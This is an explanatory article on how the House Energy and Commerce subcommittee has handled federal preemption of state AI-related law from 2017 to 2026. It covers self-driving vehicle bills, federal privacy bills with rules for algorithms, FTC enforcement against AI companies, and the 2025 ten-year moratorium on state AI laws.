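# The House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade and federal preemption of state AI laws

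## What the subcommittee does and how federal law displaces state law

The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade is part of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, one of the main lawmaking committees of the US House of Representatives. It handles consumer protection, data privacy, product safety and motor vehicle safety, and it oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. No House committee has sole jurisdiction over AI, but this subcommittee handles a good deal of AI legislation because AI products sold to the public usually raise consumer protection or privacy questions.

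Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is central to much of that legislation. States have passed AI laws while Congress has passed no general one, and members of the House have tried repeatedly to replace the state rules with a national one. Their attempts include the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in July 2025, and narrower proposals such as the FRONTIER Act. Self-driving cars are the best example of how preemption works, because the federal and state governments had already divided the regulation of cars before cars could drive themselves.

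### The panel and its powers

The subcommittee's name has changed more often than its work. It was called Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade from 2011 to 2016 and Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection in 2017 and 2018.

| Congress | Name | Chair | Ranking member (senior minority member) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117th (2021–2023) | Consumer Protection and Commerce | Jan Schakowsky, Democrat, Illinois | Gus Bilirakis, Republican, Florida |
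| 118th (2023–2025) | Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Gus Bilirakis | Jan Schakowsky |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade | Gus Bilirakis | Jan Schakowsky |

Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, chaired the full committee until January 2023 and has been its ranking member since. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, chaired it in the 118th Congress, and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, took over in the 119th. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are subcommittee members who appear repeatedly in the AI debates.

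A bill on these subjects goes first to the full committee, which usually refers it to the subcommittee. The subcommittee may hold a hearing, often on a discussion draft, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to advance it. The full committee then holds its own markup and, if it approves the bill, reports it to the House. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7389), Guthrie's bill on federal vehicle safety programs, took this route. LegiList, a bill tracker, records its referral to the committee and subcommittee on 5 February 2026 and a voice vote in the subcommittee five days later. The full committee approved it 48–1 on 21 May, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

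The subcommittee cannot send a bill to the floor, and it cannot stop the full committee from rewriting its work or acting without it. In May 2025 the full committee approved the ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill, a week before the subcommittee held its hearing on AI regulation. The subcommittee can summon FTC officials, question them in public and draft changes to the law they enforce, but it cannot set the agency's budget or order it to open a case.

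The subcommittee's jurisdiction also borders that of other committees. For self-driving vehicles, the most important boundary is with the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that Energy and Commerce is responsible for vehicle design and safety standards, while Transportation and Infrastructure is responsible for the operation of commercial trucks and buses.

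### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

Federal law prevails over conflicting state law under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state law, which is called express preemption. A court can also infer preemption because a state law interferes with a federal one, which is called implied preemption.

A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states keep or pass stricter rules. According to Duke University (2022), a floor is usually drafted as an express preemption clause with a savings clause (a list of state laws that the preemption provision does not override) that protects stricter state laws. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules. A ceiling can exist even if Congress does not state it expressly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* lists interference with a ceiling that Congress meant to establish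 as one of the grounds for implied preemption.

A moratorium stops states from enforcing their laws for a fixed period, whether or not Congress supplies a federal rule in the meantime. A private right of action lets an injured person sue under a law without waiting for a public authority to act. It matters in preemption debates because state laws often include such a right and the federal laws that replace them often do not.

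Car regulation shows how these parts fit together. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for how vehicles are built and perform. Once a NHTSA standard is in force on some aspect of performance, any state standard on that aspect must be identical to it, which makes the federal standard a ceiling. Where NHTSA has issued no standard, this particular ceiling does not exist. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic law and regulate insurance.

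The federal vehicle safety statute also has a savings clause, under which a carmaker that meets the federal standard can still face a common-law suit (one based on judge-made law, such as negligence). Despite this clause, the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a 1987 Honda without a driver's airbag in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). It found that the suit conflicted with the federal standard of the time, which was designed to give carmakers a choice of restraint systems.

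### Self-driving cars, 2017 to 2026

The division between vehicle and driver is hard to apply to a self-driving car because the driver is a component of the vehicle. A state rule on how to behave near a fire engine is plainly a traffic law when a person is driving, but when software is driving, the rule is arguably also a performance standard for vehicle equipment.

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the first SELF DRIVE Act in July 2017, and the House passed it unanimously. It would have displaced state and local policies that put "unreasonable restrictions" on self-driving vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. The Senate companion, the AV START Act, began with the same language, but senators amended it so that preemption depended on a manufacturer filing a safety evaluation report with NHTSA.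 Safety groups, cities and trial lawyers still objected, as did Senator Dianne Feinstein of California, who led the opposition. The bill died at the end of 2018 without reaching the Senate floor. Preemption was a major objection, though opponents also worried about forced arbitration and truck drivers' jobs.

The text of Latta's second version, in 2021, went further. It barred any state rule on the "design, construction, or performance" of highly automated vehicles unless the rule was identical to a federal standard. NHTSA had no standard specifically for automated driving, so states would have lost their design rules immediately and had to wait for federal ones. The bill never moved through committee, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee's draft *SELF DRIVE Act* of July 2023 kept nearly the same wording.

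The third version is narrower. Latta and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft in January 2026 that would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted. Latta introduced it in February as H.R. 7390, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). It would displace two kinds of state law:

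- laws that prohibit, "in whole or in part", the manufacture, sale or introduction into commerce of an automated driving system or a vehicle equipped with one, if the manufacturer has developed a "safety case"
- laws that require manufacturers to report crashes to a state or local government

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury. It must cover the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system can operate, cybersecurity, and the system's responses to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. It must also explain how the system complies with state and local traffic law, so the bill makes state traffic rules part of the federal duty. The weakness for states is that preemption takes effect without NHTSA's approval of the safety case, which the manufacturer writes and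 gives to the agency on request.

The savings clause lets states keep their laws on traffic, registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance and the environment, along with generally applicable consumer protection law. Complying with the federal duty is also no defense to common-law liability. The clause does not list operating permits, such as the one California requires before a company can run driverless cars on public roads. A court would have to decide whether such a requirement prohibits a vehicle "in part".

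Manufacturers would report crashes to a national database instead of filing state crash reports. They would have 30 days from the crash or 10 days from learning of it, whichever came later. State agencies could see the data under federal confidentiality rules. On crash reporting, the bill would set a ceiling, so states could not require faster or fuller reports.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed the draft in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) for the subcommittee's January hearing, saying it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft would remove manufacturers' accountability to state and local governments and collect less crash information than NHTSA already does. The patchwork argument has some force for trucks, which cross state lines, but it is harder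 to make for robotaxis, which operate city by city. The Eno Center for Transportation points out that robotaxi services have opened in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Phoenix without a federal framework.

On 10 February 2026 the subcommittee advanced H.R. 7390 on a 12–11 vote. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. At the full committee's May markup, Latta offered a self-driving framework as an amendment to H.R. 7389. He withdrew it after Guthrie and Pallone promised to advance legislation over the summer, according to Legis1, a congressional news service.

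The Transportation committee moved faster, voting 62–2 on 22 May to approve the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a highway bill with a framework for self-driving trucks and buses. The title used by Peters and colleagues suggests that the House had voted, but only the committee had. This framework also relies on a safety case, but it requires the manufacturer to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill's effect on state law is modest. It extends an existing federal power over state truck safety rules to automated trucks, which Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* describes as opening the door to preemption only slightly. This restraint may help explain the lopsided vote, although members had many other reasons to support a $580 billion highway bill.

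Some cities want Congress to regulate more. After robotaxis disrupted San Francisco traffic on 4 July 2026 and malfunctioned in a power outage, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, endorsed a bill by Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat on the subcommittee, to restrict autonomous vehicles, especially around first responders. DiFeliciantonio (2026) notes in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that Lurie promoted Waymo's expansion when he took office.

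### What H.R. 7389 does to state law

The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act contains no major provisions on self-driving vehicles, so its effect on state law is small. The text Guthrie brought to the May markup, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), does contain an express preemption clause, in section 256. Guthrie nonetheless told members at the markup, according to Legis1, "There's no preemption in the bill." The clause covers requests to cut off an abuser's remote access to a connected car. Carmakers would have to act on a request within two business days, and states could no longer prescribe their own process for such requests or require particular in-vehicle equipment for them. State common law and state laws on fraud, privacy and data security would survive.

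Guthrie was answering a question about a different part of the bill, on the right to repair, and his description matches the text of that part. It requires manufacturers to honor repair agreements that the industry signed in 2014 and 2015. It has no preemption clause, and under section 205 it does not affect certain state laws, including those on relations between manufacturers, distributors and dealers.

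Trahan was worried because the list does not mention relations between manufacturers and consumers, the subject of the repair law that Massachusetts voters approved in 2020 with 75 percent support. A court could read the omission as deliberate and find implied preemption. Her concern seems reasonable under *Geier*, though section 205 also saves state statutes that supplement common-law rights, and a court might find that this covers the Massachusetts law. Trahan's Massachusetts colleague Jake Auchincloss cast the only vote against the bill. Guthrie and Pallone agreed to work with the state's attorney general before a floor vote.

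Leaders planned to pair the bill with the highway bill. Ogozalek (2026) reported in *Graves* that Sam Graves, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Transportation committee, postponed the highway bill in mid-July until after the August recess. The existing highway law was due to expire on 30 September.

### The FTC's existing power over AI

The FTC can act against an AI company without an AI statute, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices whatever the technology. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, and the FTC generally cannot seek a civil penalty for a first violation unless the company has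 broken a specific rule or order.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases together. One was a conventional false-advertising case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews with little input from the user. That case raised the harder question of when a company is responsible for what its customers might do with a general tool, and the two Republican commissioners dissented. In December 2025, under Republican leadership, the FTC set the Rytr order aside, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

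In the preemption debate, members who want fewer state laws often point to the laws already in force. At the hearing of 21 May 2025, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), Bilirakis argued that longstanding consumer protection laws already cover AI and that Congress should be careful about adding obligations. Schakowsky replied that people were already losing money to scams and that the right length for a moratorium was "zero time".

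In 2026, members made more specific requests of the FTC, in the form of bill text. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and a Democratic co-sponsor wanted the agency to police carmakers' restrictions on repair. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, wrote the Know Before You Drive Act to stop manufacturers from passing off driver assistance as self-driving. In her version, NHTSA, the FTC and state attorneys general would all enforce the ban, according to the staff memo for the February markup, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). The version in the May substitute to H.R. 7389 gives enforcement to the FTC alone, in consultation with NHTSA, and treats a breach as a rule violation, which allows penalties for a first offense. Because the section has no preemption clause, state attorneys general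 could still sue a carmaker under their own deceptive-practices laws.

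## Privacy bills and their rules for algorithms, 2017 to 2026

The subcommittee first took up AI through its work on personal data. In November 2017 it held a joint hearing with the committee's communications panel on how companies' algorithms handle consumers' data and determine what they see. In January 2020 it questioned a Facebook executive and several outside experts about deepfakes and manipulative website design. In 2019 Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have directed the FTC to require large companies to assess their automated decision systems for bias and other harms. The bill expressly preserved state law. It went to the full committee, which never voted on it. General privacy bills also stalled, usually over preemption and private lawsuits. When committee staff circulated a bipartisan privacy draft in December 2019, they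 bracketed both issues as unresolved. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wanted federal minimum standards that states could exceed and people could enforce in court, while Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, wanted federal standards that states could not exceed, with no private lawsuits.

### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (H.R. 8152) was the first of these bills to get through the full committee. Pallone introduced it on 21 June 2022 with McMorris Rodgers, Schakowsky and Bilirakis. The four were the senior Democrats and Republicans on the full committee and the subcommittee. The subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote two days later, according to Plural Policy's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). Democrats had agreed to override stricter state laws, and Republicans had agreed to let individuals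 sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) noted that some commentators considered these compromises novel.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the report that accompanied the bill, contains the final committee text. The bill's central rule, data minimization, let a company collect, process or transfer personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product the person had asked for, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes. These ranged from fraud prevention to targeted advertising, which people could refuse. Companies could handle sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and advertising was not an accepted purpose. A company could not get around the rule by writing a broader privacy policy.

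The rule would have covered only part of AI training. Companies could have used data they already held to improve the product they had collected it for. The bill also exempted publicly available information, including websites open to anyone, so it would not have applied to much of the text that developers use to train chatbots.

Section 207 dealt with algorithms directly. It barred companies from using personal data in ways that deny people equal access to goods or services because of their race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. A company could still process such data to test its own systems for discrimination. The bill excluded information that employers collect about job applicants, so a biased hiring tool would have remained mostly a matter for existing employment law and the states.

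The same section required impact assessments. They applied to a "covered algorithm", meaning one that uses AI or similarly complex techniques to make or assist decisions involving personal data. The definition included systems that rank or recommend content. The duty to file fell on large data holders, companies with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handled the data of more than five million people or devices and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. If such a company used an algorithm that posed a "consequential risk of harm", it had to assess it within two years of enactment and every year after that. Each assessment had to include:

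- how the company designed the algorithm, and for what purpose
- the data that went into it, including any training data, and the outputs
- whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose
- what the company was doing to reduce potential harms, including harms to minors, unequal access to housing, jobs, health care or credit, and disparate impact by race, sex or political party registration

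Any company, including smaller ones, that knowingly developed an algorithm for consequential decisions had a separate duty to evaluate the algorithm's design and training data before deployment.

Companies had to send both kinds of document to the FTC within 30 days of finishing them, and to Congress on request. Publishing a summary was optional, and companies could redact trade secrets. They could use an algorithm without the FTC's prior approval. A person harmed by discrimination could sue under section 207, but nobody could sue a company for skipping its assessment or doing it badly. The system therefore depended on the FTC having enough staff to read the documents.

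The act limited private lawsuits in other ways. They could not begin until two years after it took effect, and plaintiffs had to notify the FTC and their state attorney general. Plaintiffs could win compensation for actual harm but not a fixed sum per violation. They could sue over the stricter rule for sensitive data but not over the general data minimization rule.

The preemption clause would have displaced any state law "covered by the provisions of this Act". A savings clause listed 19 categories of law that would survive, including general consumer protection law, civil rights law, contract and tort law, and state rules on data breaches, health information, employee privacy and facial recognition. It also named individual statutes, including Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which lets people sue companies that take their fingerprints or face scans without consent, and the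 California provision that lets people sue after a data breach. The bill would have displaced the general privacy laws of California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut, the states that had passed one by then. California's law also instructed its privacy agency to write rules on automated decision-making, and displacing that instruction would probably have been the bill's most important effect on state AI regulation.

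### California's objection

The full committee approved the bill 53–2 on 20 July 2022. Pepper's *House committee advances bipartisan federal data privacy bill to full chamber* reported that Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats, cast the two votes against it. The committee had rejected, by a wide margin, Eshoo's amendment to make the bill a minimum standard that states could exceed.

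California's governor and its privacy agency also opposed the bill. They argued that it offered weaker protection than state law in some respects and would prevent the state from adding stronger protections later. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, endorsed their concern in a statement on 1 September and did not schedule a vote. In the Senate, Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, considered the bill's enforcement provisions too weak and would not take it up.

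Supporters replied that the federal rules were stronger than California's on most points that mattered. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that normally opposes federal limits on how strict state laws can be, backed the bill for this reason. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, EPIC's deputy director recalled that the group disagreed with the preemption provisions but found the substantive rules largely stronger than existing state laws (Fitzgerald, 2026). Parts of the bill support this view. It would have let people ask all registered data brokers (companies that trade in data about people they have no direct dealings with) to delete their data in a single request. California created a similar right a year later in its Delete Act. The bill would also have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law.

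The reply is less convincing about the future. California has amended its privacy rules repeatedly, and under a federal ceiling it would have needed Congress to act each time. How much this matters depends on how often Congress would update the law, and its record on privacy gives little reason to expect frequent updates.

The committee reported the *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* on 30 December 2022, and the bill was placed on the Union Calendar, the list of bills awaiting floor action (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022). The Congress ended four days later. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, wrote incorrectly that the bill failed to advance out of committee.

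### Privacy first, 2023 to 2024

In the autumn of 2023 the committee's subcommittees held a series of hearings on AI. At the Commerce subcommittee's hearing on 18 October, McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the full committee, argued that a national privacy law had to come first. AI systems learn from personal data and use it to make decisions about people, so a limit on collecting that data would constrain many systems. It would also give developers one national rule before the states had written many of their own.

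Her argument works well for systems that set insurance prices or target advertisements, but less well for dangers that have little to do with personal data, such as a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. Making AI rules wait for a bill that had already failed once was also risky, and the 118th Congress ended with neither a general privacy law nor general AI rules.

Two narrower data bills from the full committee did become law in April 2024. One bars data brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or companies those countries control. The other required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to US app stores.

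McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell released their own compromise, the American Privacy Rights Act, on 7 April 2024. The draft kept data minimization, the discrimination ban and the algorithm assessments. It added a right to opt out of the use of algorithms in consequential decisions, such as those on housing or credit. Its preemption was broader in some respects. Quinlan lists the Illinois biometric law and Washington State's My Health My Data Act among the stronger state protections at risk. The draft did let Illinois residents claim damages similar to those under their state law, but in a federal lawsuit.

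The subcommittee approved the draft by voice vote on 23 May. On 20 June the committee's Republican leadership circulated a new version without the discrimination ban, the algorithm assessments or the new opt-out. The change was meant to win over House Republican leaders, who disliked the bill, but the bill lost other supporters. Civil rights groups, including the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, urged members to oppose the new text. McMorris Rodgers introduced it as H.R. 8818 on 25 June and scheduled a full committee markup for 27 June, but canceled it shortly before it was due to start. Republican leaders still objected, particularly to allowing private lawsuits. In May 2025 Trahan was still complaining that party leaders had killed the bill.

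Deleting the algorithm provisions may have made state laws on algorithmic discrimination more likely to survive, because the bill displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions and no longer had a rule on that subject. Colorado had enacted such a law a month earlier.

### The SECURE Data Act

Guthrie started again in February 2025 with an all-Republican privacy working group led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania, the full committee's vice chair. The group received more than 250 written submissions and consulted at least 170 organizations, according to StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026). Joyce told the subcommittee that his assignment was to find a bill that committee Republicans could agree on, which had been difficult in the previous Congress.

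Joyce introduced the resulting bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), on 21 April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) lists eight original cosponsors, all Republicans, including Obernolte.

The bill follows the model of most state privacy laws. People could see, correct, delete and move their data, and could opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data, and data brokers would have to register. The bill's data minimization provision is much weaker than the 2022 rule. As Fitzgerald described it, a company only has to limit collection to the purposes it has disclosed, so a longer privacy policy permits more collection. Connecticut has a similar rule, which its attorney general has called an "exploitable standard".

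The bill would let people opt out of what the Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) calls "certain profiling decisions". Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. In Virginia's privacy law, an early example of the same model, the equivalent right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on lending or housing. An opt-out is useful only to people who know they are being profiled. The SECURE Data Act does not require algorithms to be assessed, and it has no discrimination ban like the one in the 2022 bill.

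Its preemption clause reaches state laws that relate to the act's provisions. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), a railroad case, the Supreme Court treated "covering" as a narrower term than "relating to," because federal rules cover the subject of a state law only if they substantially subsume it. "Relating to" can require only a connection. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Court held that a federal law preempting state rules "relating to" airline rates, routes or services stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. The Court has since put some limits on the phrase because almost anything can relate to anything else, but it remains among the broadest that Congress uses.

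Under this wording, the federal bill could preempt a state AI law even where the bill puts no comparable duty on companies. A state rule requiring a bank to test its lending algorithm for bias would be vulnerable, because the algorithm profiles people using their personal data. A rule requiring an AI developer to test whether its model can help build a weapon would be much harder to connect to the bill. EPIC attached to its testimony a list of state laws it believed the bill could preempt, including laws on AI accountability.

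The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act, and individuals could not sue. Enforcers would first have to give a company written notice and 45 days to fix the violation. Fitzgerald pointed to a Texas lawsuit accusing the insurer Allstate of secretly collecting and selling drivers' location data. Under the bill, she argued, a company in that position could stop within 45 days and escape any penalty. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, preferred enforcement by agencies, arguing that private lawsuits raise costs and produce inconsistent results.

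### The hearing of 3 June 2026

Members divided along party lines at the subcommittee's hearing on the bill. Schakowsky complained that Republicans had left Democrats out of the drafting. In *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026), Pallone said the bill's limits on data collection amounted to "notice-and-consent." He also said the bill would invalidate state laws on subjects such as wiretapping, robocalls and children's online safety.

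Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made the best case for the bill. She told members that only one state had a comprehensive privacy law in force when the committee approved its 2022 bill (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*). By June 2026, 22 states had enacted one, and 21 of those laws shared the same structure. Ten Democratic and eleven Republican governors had signed them. Congress could therefore adopt a model that both parties had already accepted in the states, and extend it to people in states without such a law. Goodloe added that at least 30 amendments had begun to make the state laws diverge.

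Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce put the cost of fragmented privacy law at up to $1 trillion, with $200 billion falling on small businesses. The full committee had used the same figures in 2022. The figures come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which estimated the cost over ten years if every state passed its own law. But if 21 laws are as consistent as Goodloe described, complying with all of them should cost much less than complying with 50 unrelated ones.

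Fitzgerald agreed that the state laws are similar but objected to what the bill leaves out. Nineteen of the 22 require companies to assess the risks of certain data processing, and the bill does not. Twelve require companies to honor a browser setting that opts a person out of data sales everywhere at once, while the bill would give the Commerce Department three years to study whether such a tool is feasible. These omissions are hard to reconcile with Bilirakis's claim that the bill takes the best ideas from state laws. For AI, the missing risk assessments matter most, because they are the closest thing to a check on algorithms in most state privacy laws.

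Maryland's privacy law limits data collection to what a requested product or service needs, wording that Fitzgerald traced to the committee's own 2022 bill. The committee approved that wording 53–2, but four years later it was considering a bill that would override it in Maryland. Fitzgerald concluded that the new bill would be worse than no federal law. That conclusion is persuasive for Maryland or California, but less so for a state with no general privacy law, whose residents would gain rights. Even so, that state would lose the power to pass stronger protections. Hawaii's consumer protection office opposed the bill on that ground, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026).

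| Bill | Preemption | Private lawsuits | Duties on algorithms | Last step reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Ceiling for state laws "covered by" the act, with 19 categories saved | Yes, after two years and for some violations | Discrimination ban, impact assessments, design evaluations | Full committee approval, 53–2; no floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Ceiling for state laws "covered by" the act, with a list of exceptions | Yes | Similar duties plus an opt-out, all removed in June 2024 | Subcommittee approval; full committee markup canceled |
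| SECURE Data Act (2026) | Ceiling for state laws that relate to the act | No | Opt-out from certain profiling | Subcommittee hearing |

By late September 2026, neither the subcommittee nor the full committee had voted on the SECURE Data Act. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan at that time that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law that year was "vanishingly small". Some of the act's subject matter had moved into bills about children. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reported that House members had announced a bipartisan agreement in June to add privacy and data broker provisions to an online safety bill. On 1 September the subcommittee advanced a parental consent bill by Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican.

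Democrats then won both chambers in November and will control the committee's agenda from January 2027 (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). The SECURE Data Act will expire with the current Congress on 3 January unless both chambers pass it first. Pallone said at the June hearing that he still wanted a national privacy law, but only if it exceeded the strongest state protections.

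## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May to July 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Unlike the privacy bills, which would have replaced state laws with federal duties, the proposal included no federal AI rule. They put it in a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so they could hope to pass it without Democratic votes.

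The moratorium came from the full committee. Its majority staff published the text on Sunday 11 May, as IAPP reported, two days before the committee's markup. The subcommittee held no markup and did not discuss the text until a hearing on 21 May.

### What the text covered

The ban was in section 43201 of the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Title IV—Energy and Commerce, Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), behind a set of provisions on auctioning radio spectrum. The section first gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI and to improve its cybersecurity. It then barred every state, city and county from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" three kinds of technology for ten years:

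- **AI models:** software components that implement AI and use computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from defined inputs
- **AI systems:** hardware, software, data systems and tools of every kind that run on AI, "in whole or in part"
- **automated decision systems:** computational processes that issue a score, classification, recommendation or other simplified output "to materially influence or replace human decision making"

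The last definition covered more than AI. It included processes derived from statistical modeling or data analytics, so a conventional credit score would probably have qualified. States could still have passed new laws on these technologies but could not have enforced them until 2035.

A rule of construction, which worked as a savings clause, set out four descriptions of laws that states could go on enforcing:

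- laws whose "primary purpose and effect" is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help people deploy it
- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning, procurement or similar procedures so as to encourage the adoption of AI
- laws that impose no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design, documentation or liability rule, unless federal law imposes it too or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on comparable systems without AI
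- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems

The drafters joined these four descriptions with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to fit all four to qualify for the exception. An ordinary consumer protection law would then have failed because its main purpose is not to help AI. A court could have avoided that result by finding that such a law does not regulate AI and so needs no exception.

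House Republicans revised the section before the floor vote. According to IAPP, the new version covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties. The interstate commerce wording probably had little effect, since most commercial AI products cross state lines. The revision also did not fix the "and" problem. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces the House-passed text, which joins some of the conditions with "or" and others with "and". This makes it harder to dismiss the "and" as a mistake.

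### Which state laws would have fallen

Most of the effects in this table follow *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, in which Senator Maria Cantwell's staff applied the moratorium's text to existing laws.

| State law | What it does | Likely effect of the House text |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | Requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Unenforceable |
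| Privacy laws in 17 states | Let people opt out of profiling, among other rights | Profiling provisions unenforceable, the rest mostly intact |
| Maryland's AI Governance Act | Bars state agencies from buying AI that does not meet the act's requirements | Unenforceable for commercial AI |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Protects a person's voice from unauthorized imitation | Disputed |
| Washington's law on fabricated intimate images | Lets victims sue | Disputed |
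| General consumer protection and civil rights laws | Ban deception and discrimination by any means | Meant to survive |

Colorado's act is the clearest case because it regulates AI systems by name and imposes duties that do not apply to comparable software. The law was due to take effect in February 2026.

It is less clear whether the moratorium would have blocked Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Cantwell thought it could, because the act specifically mentions AI. But she also described the act as covering any simulation of a voice, and a human impersonator can simulate a voice too, so Tennessee would have had a good argument that the act applies equally to comparable technology. The act's separate liability for tools made mainly to produce unauthorized copies would have been more vulnerable.

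Under the revised text, a state could have prosecuted a person who made a sexual deepfake, but the victim might have lost the right to sue. Cantwell acknowledged that courts might treat Washington's law as neutral and let it stand.

Jay Obernolte maintained that states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI, including their bans on fraud and deception. That was evidently the aim, and the exception for generally applicable laws supports his reading, but the "and" in the bill's text does not. Companies sued by a state would have had good reason to cite that wording in their defense.

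The law firm DLA Piper, quoted by the Transparency Coalition, noted the argument that the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states, denies Congress the power to impose such a moratorium. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a valid preemption provision must regulate private parties, not states. The moratorium was directed at states and imposed no duties on AI companies. Its defenders could have answered that it gave companies a right to operate free of state AI rules. The Court in *Murphy* explained the preemption clause in the federal airline deregulation law in the same way.

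### From the committee to the House floor

The full committee took up the text at an overnight markup that began on 13 May. Frank Pallone offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", but it failed 24–29 (Privacy Daily, 2025). Brett Guthrie replied that Congress should work across party lines on a single national standard. The committee then approved the communications subtitle 29–24 without changes (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Full Committee Markup*, 2025).

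The House passed the budget bill 215–214 on 22 May. Members were voting on more than 1,000 pages of tax and spending policy, so the vote is weak evidence of how many of them wanted the moratorium.

### The subcommittee hearing of 21 May

The subcommittee held its hearing the day before the House vote. Obernolte said the hearing had been planned before the markup, and Yvette Clarke complained that members should have had the discussion before voting. Gus Bilirakis opened with the risks of European-style regulation, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript shows that the moratorium soon dominated the discussion.

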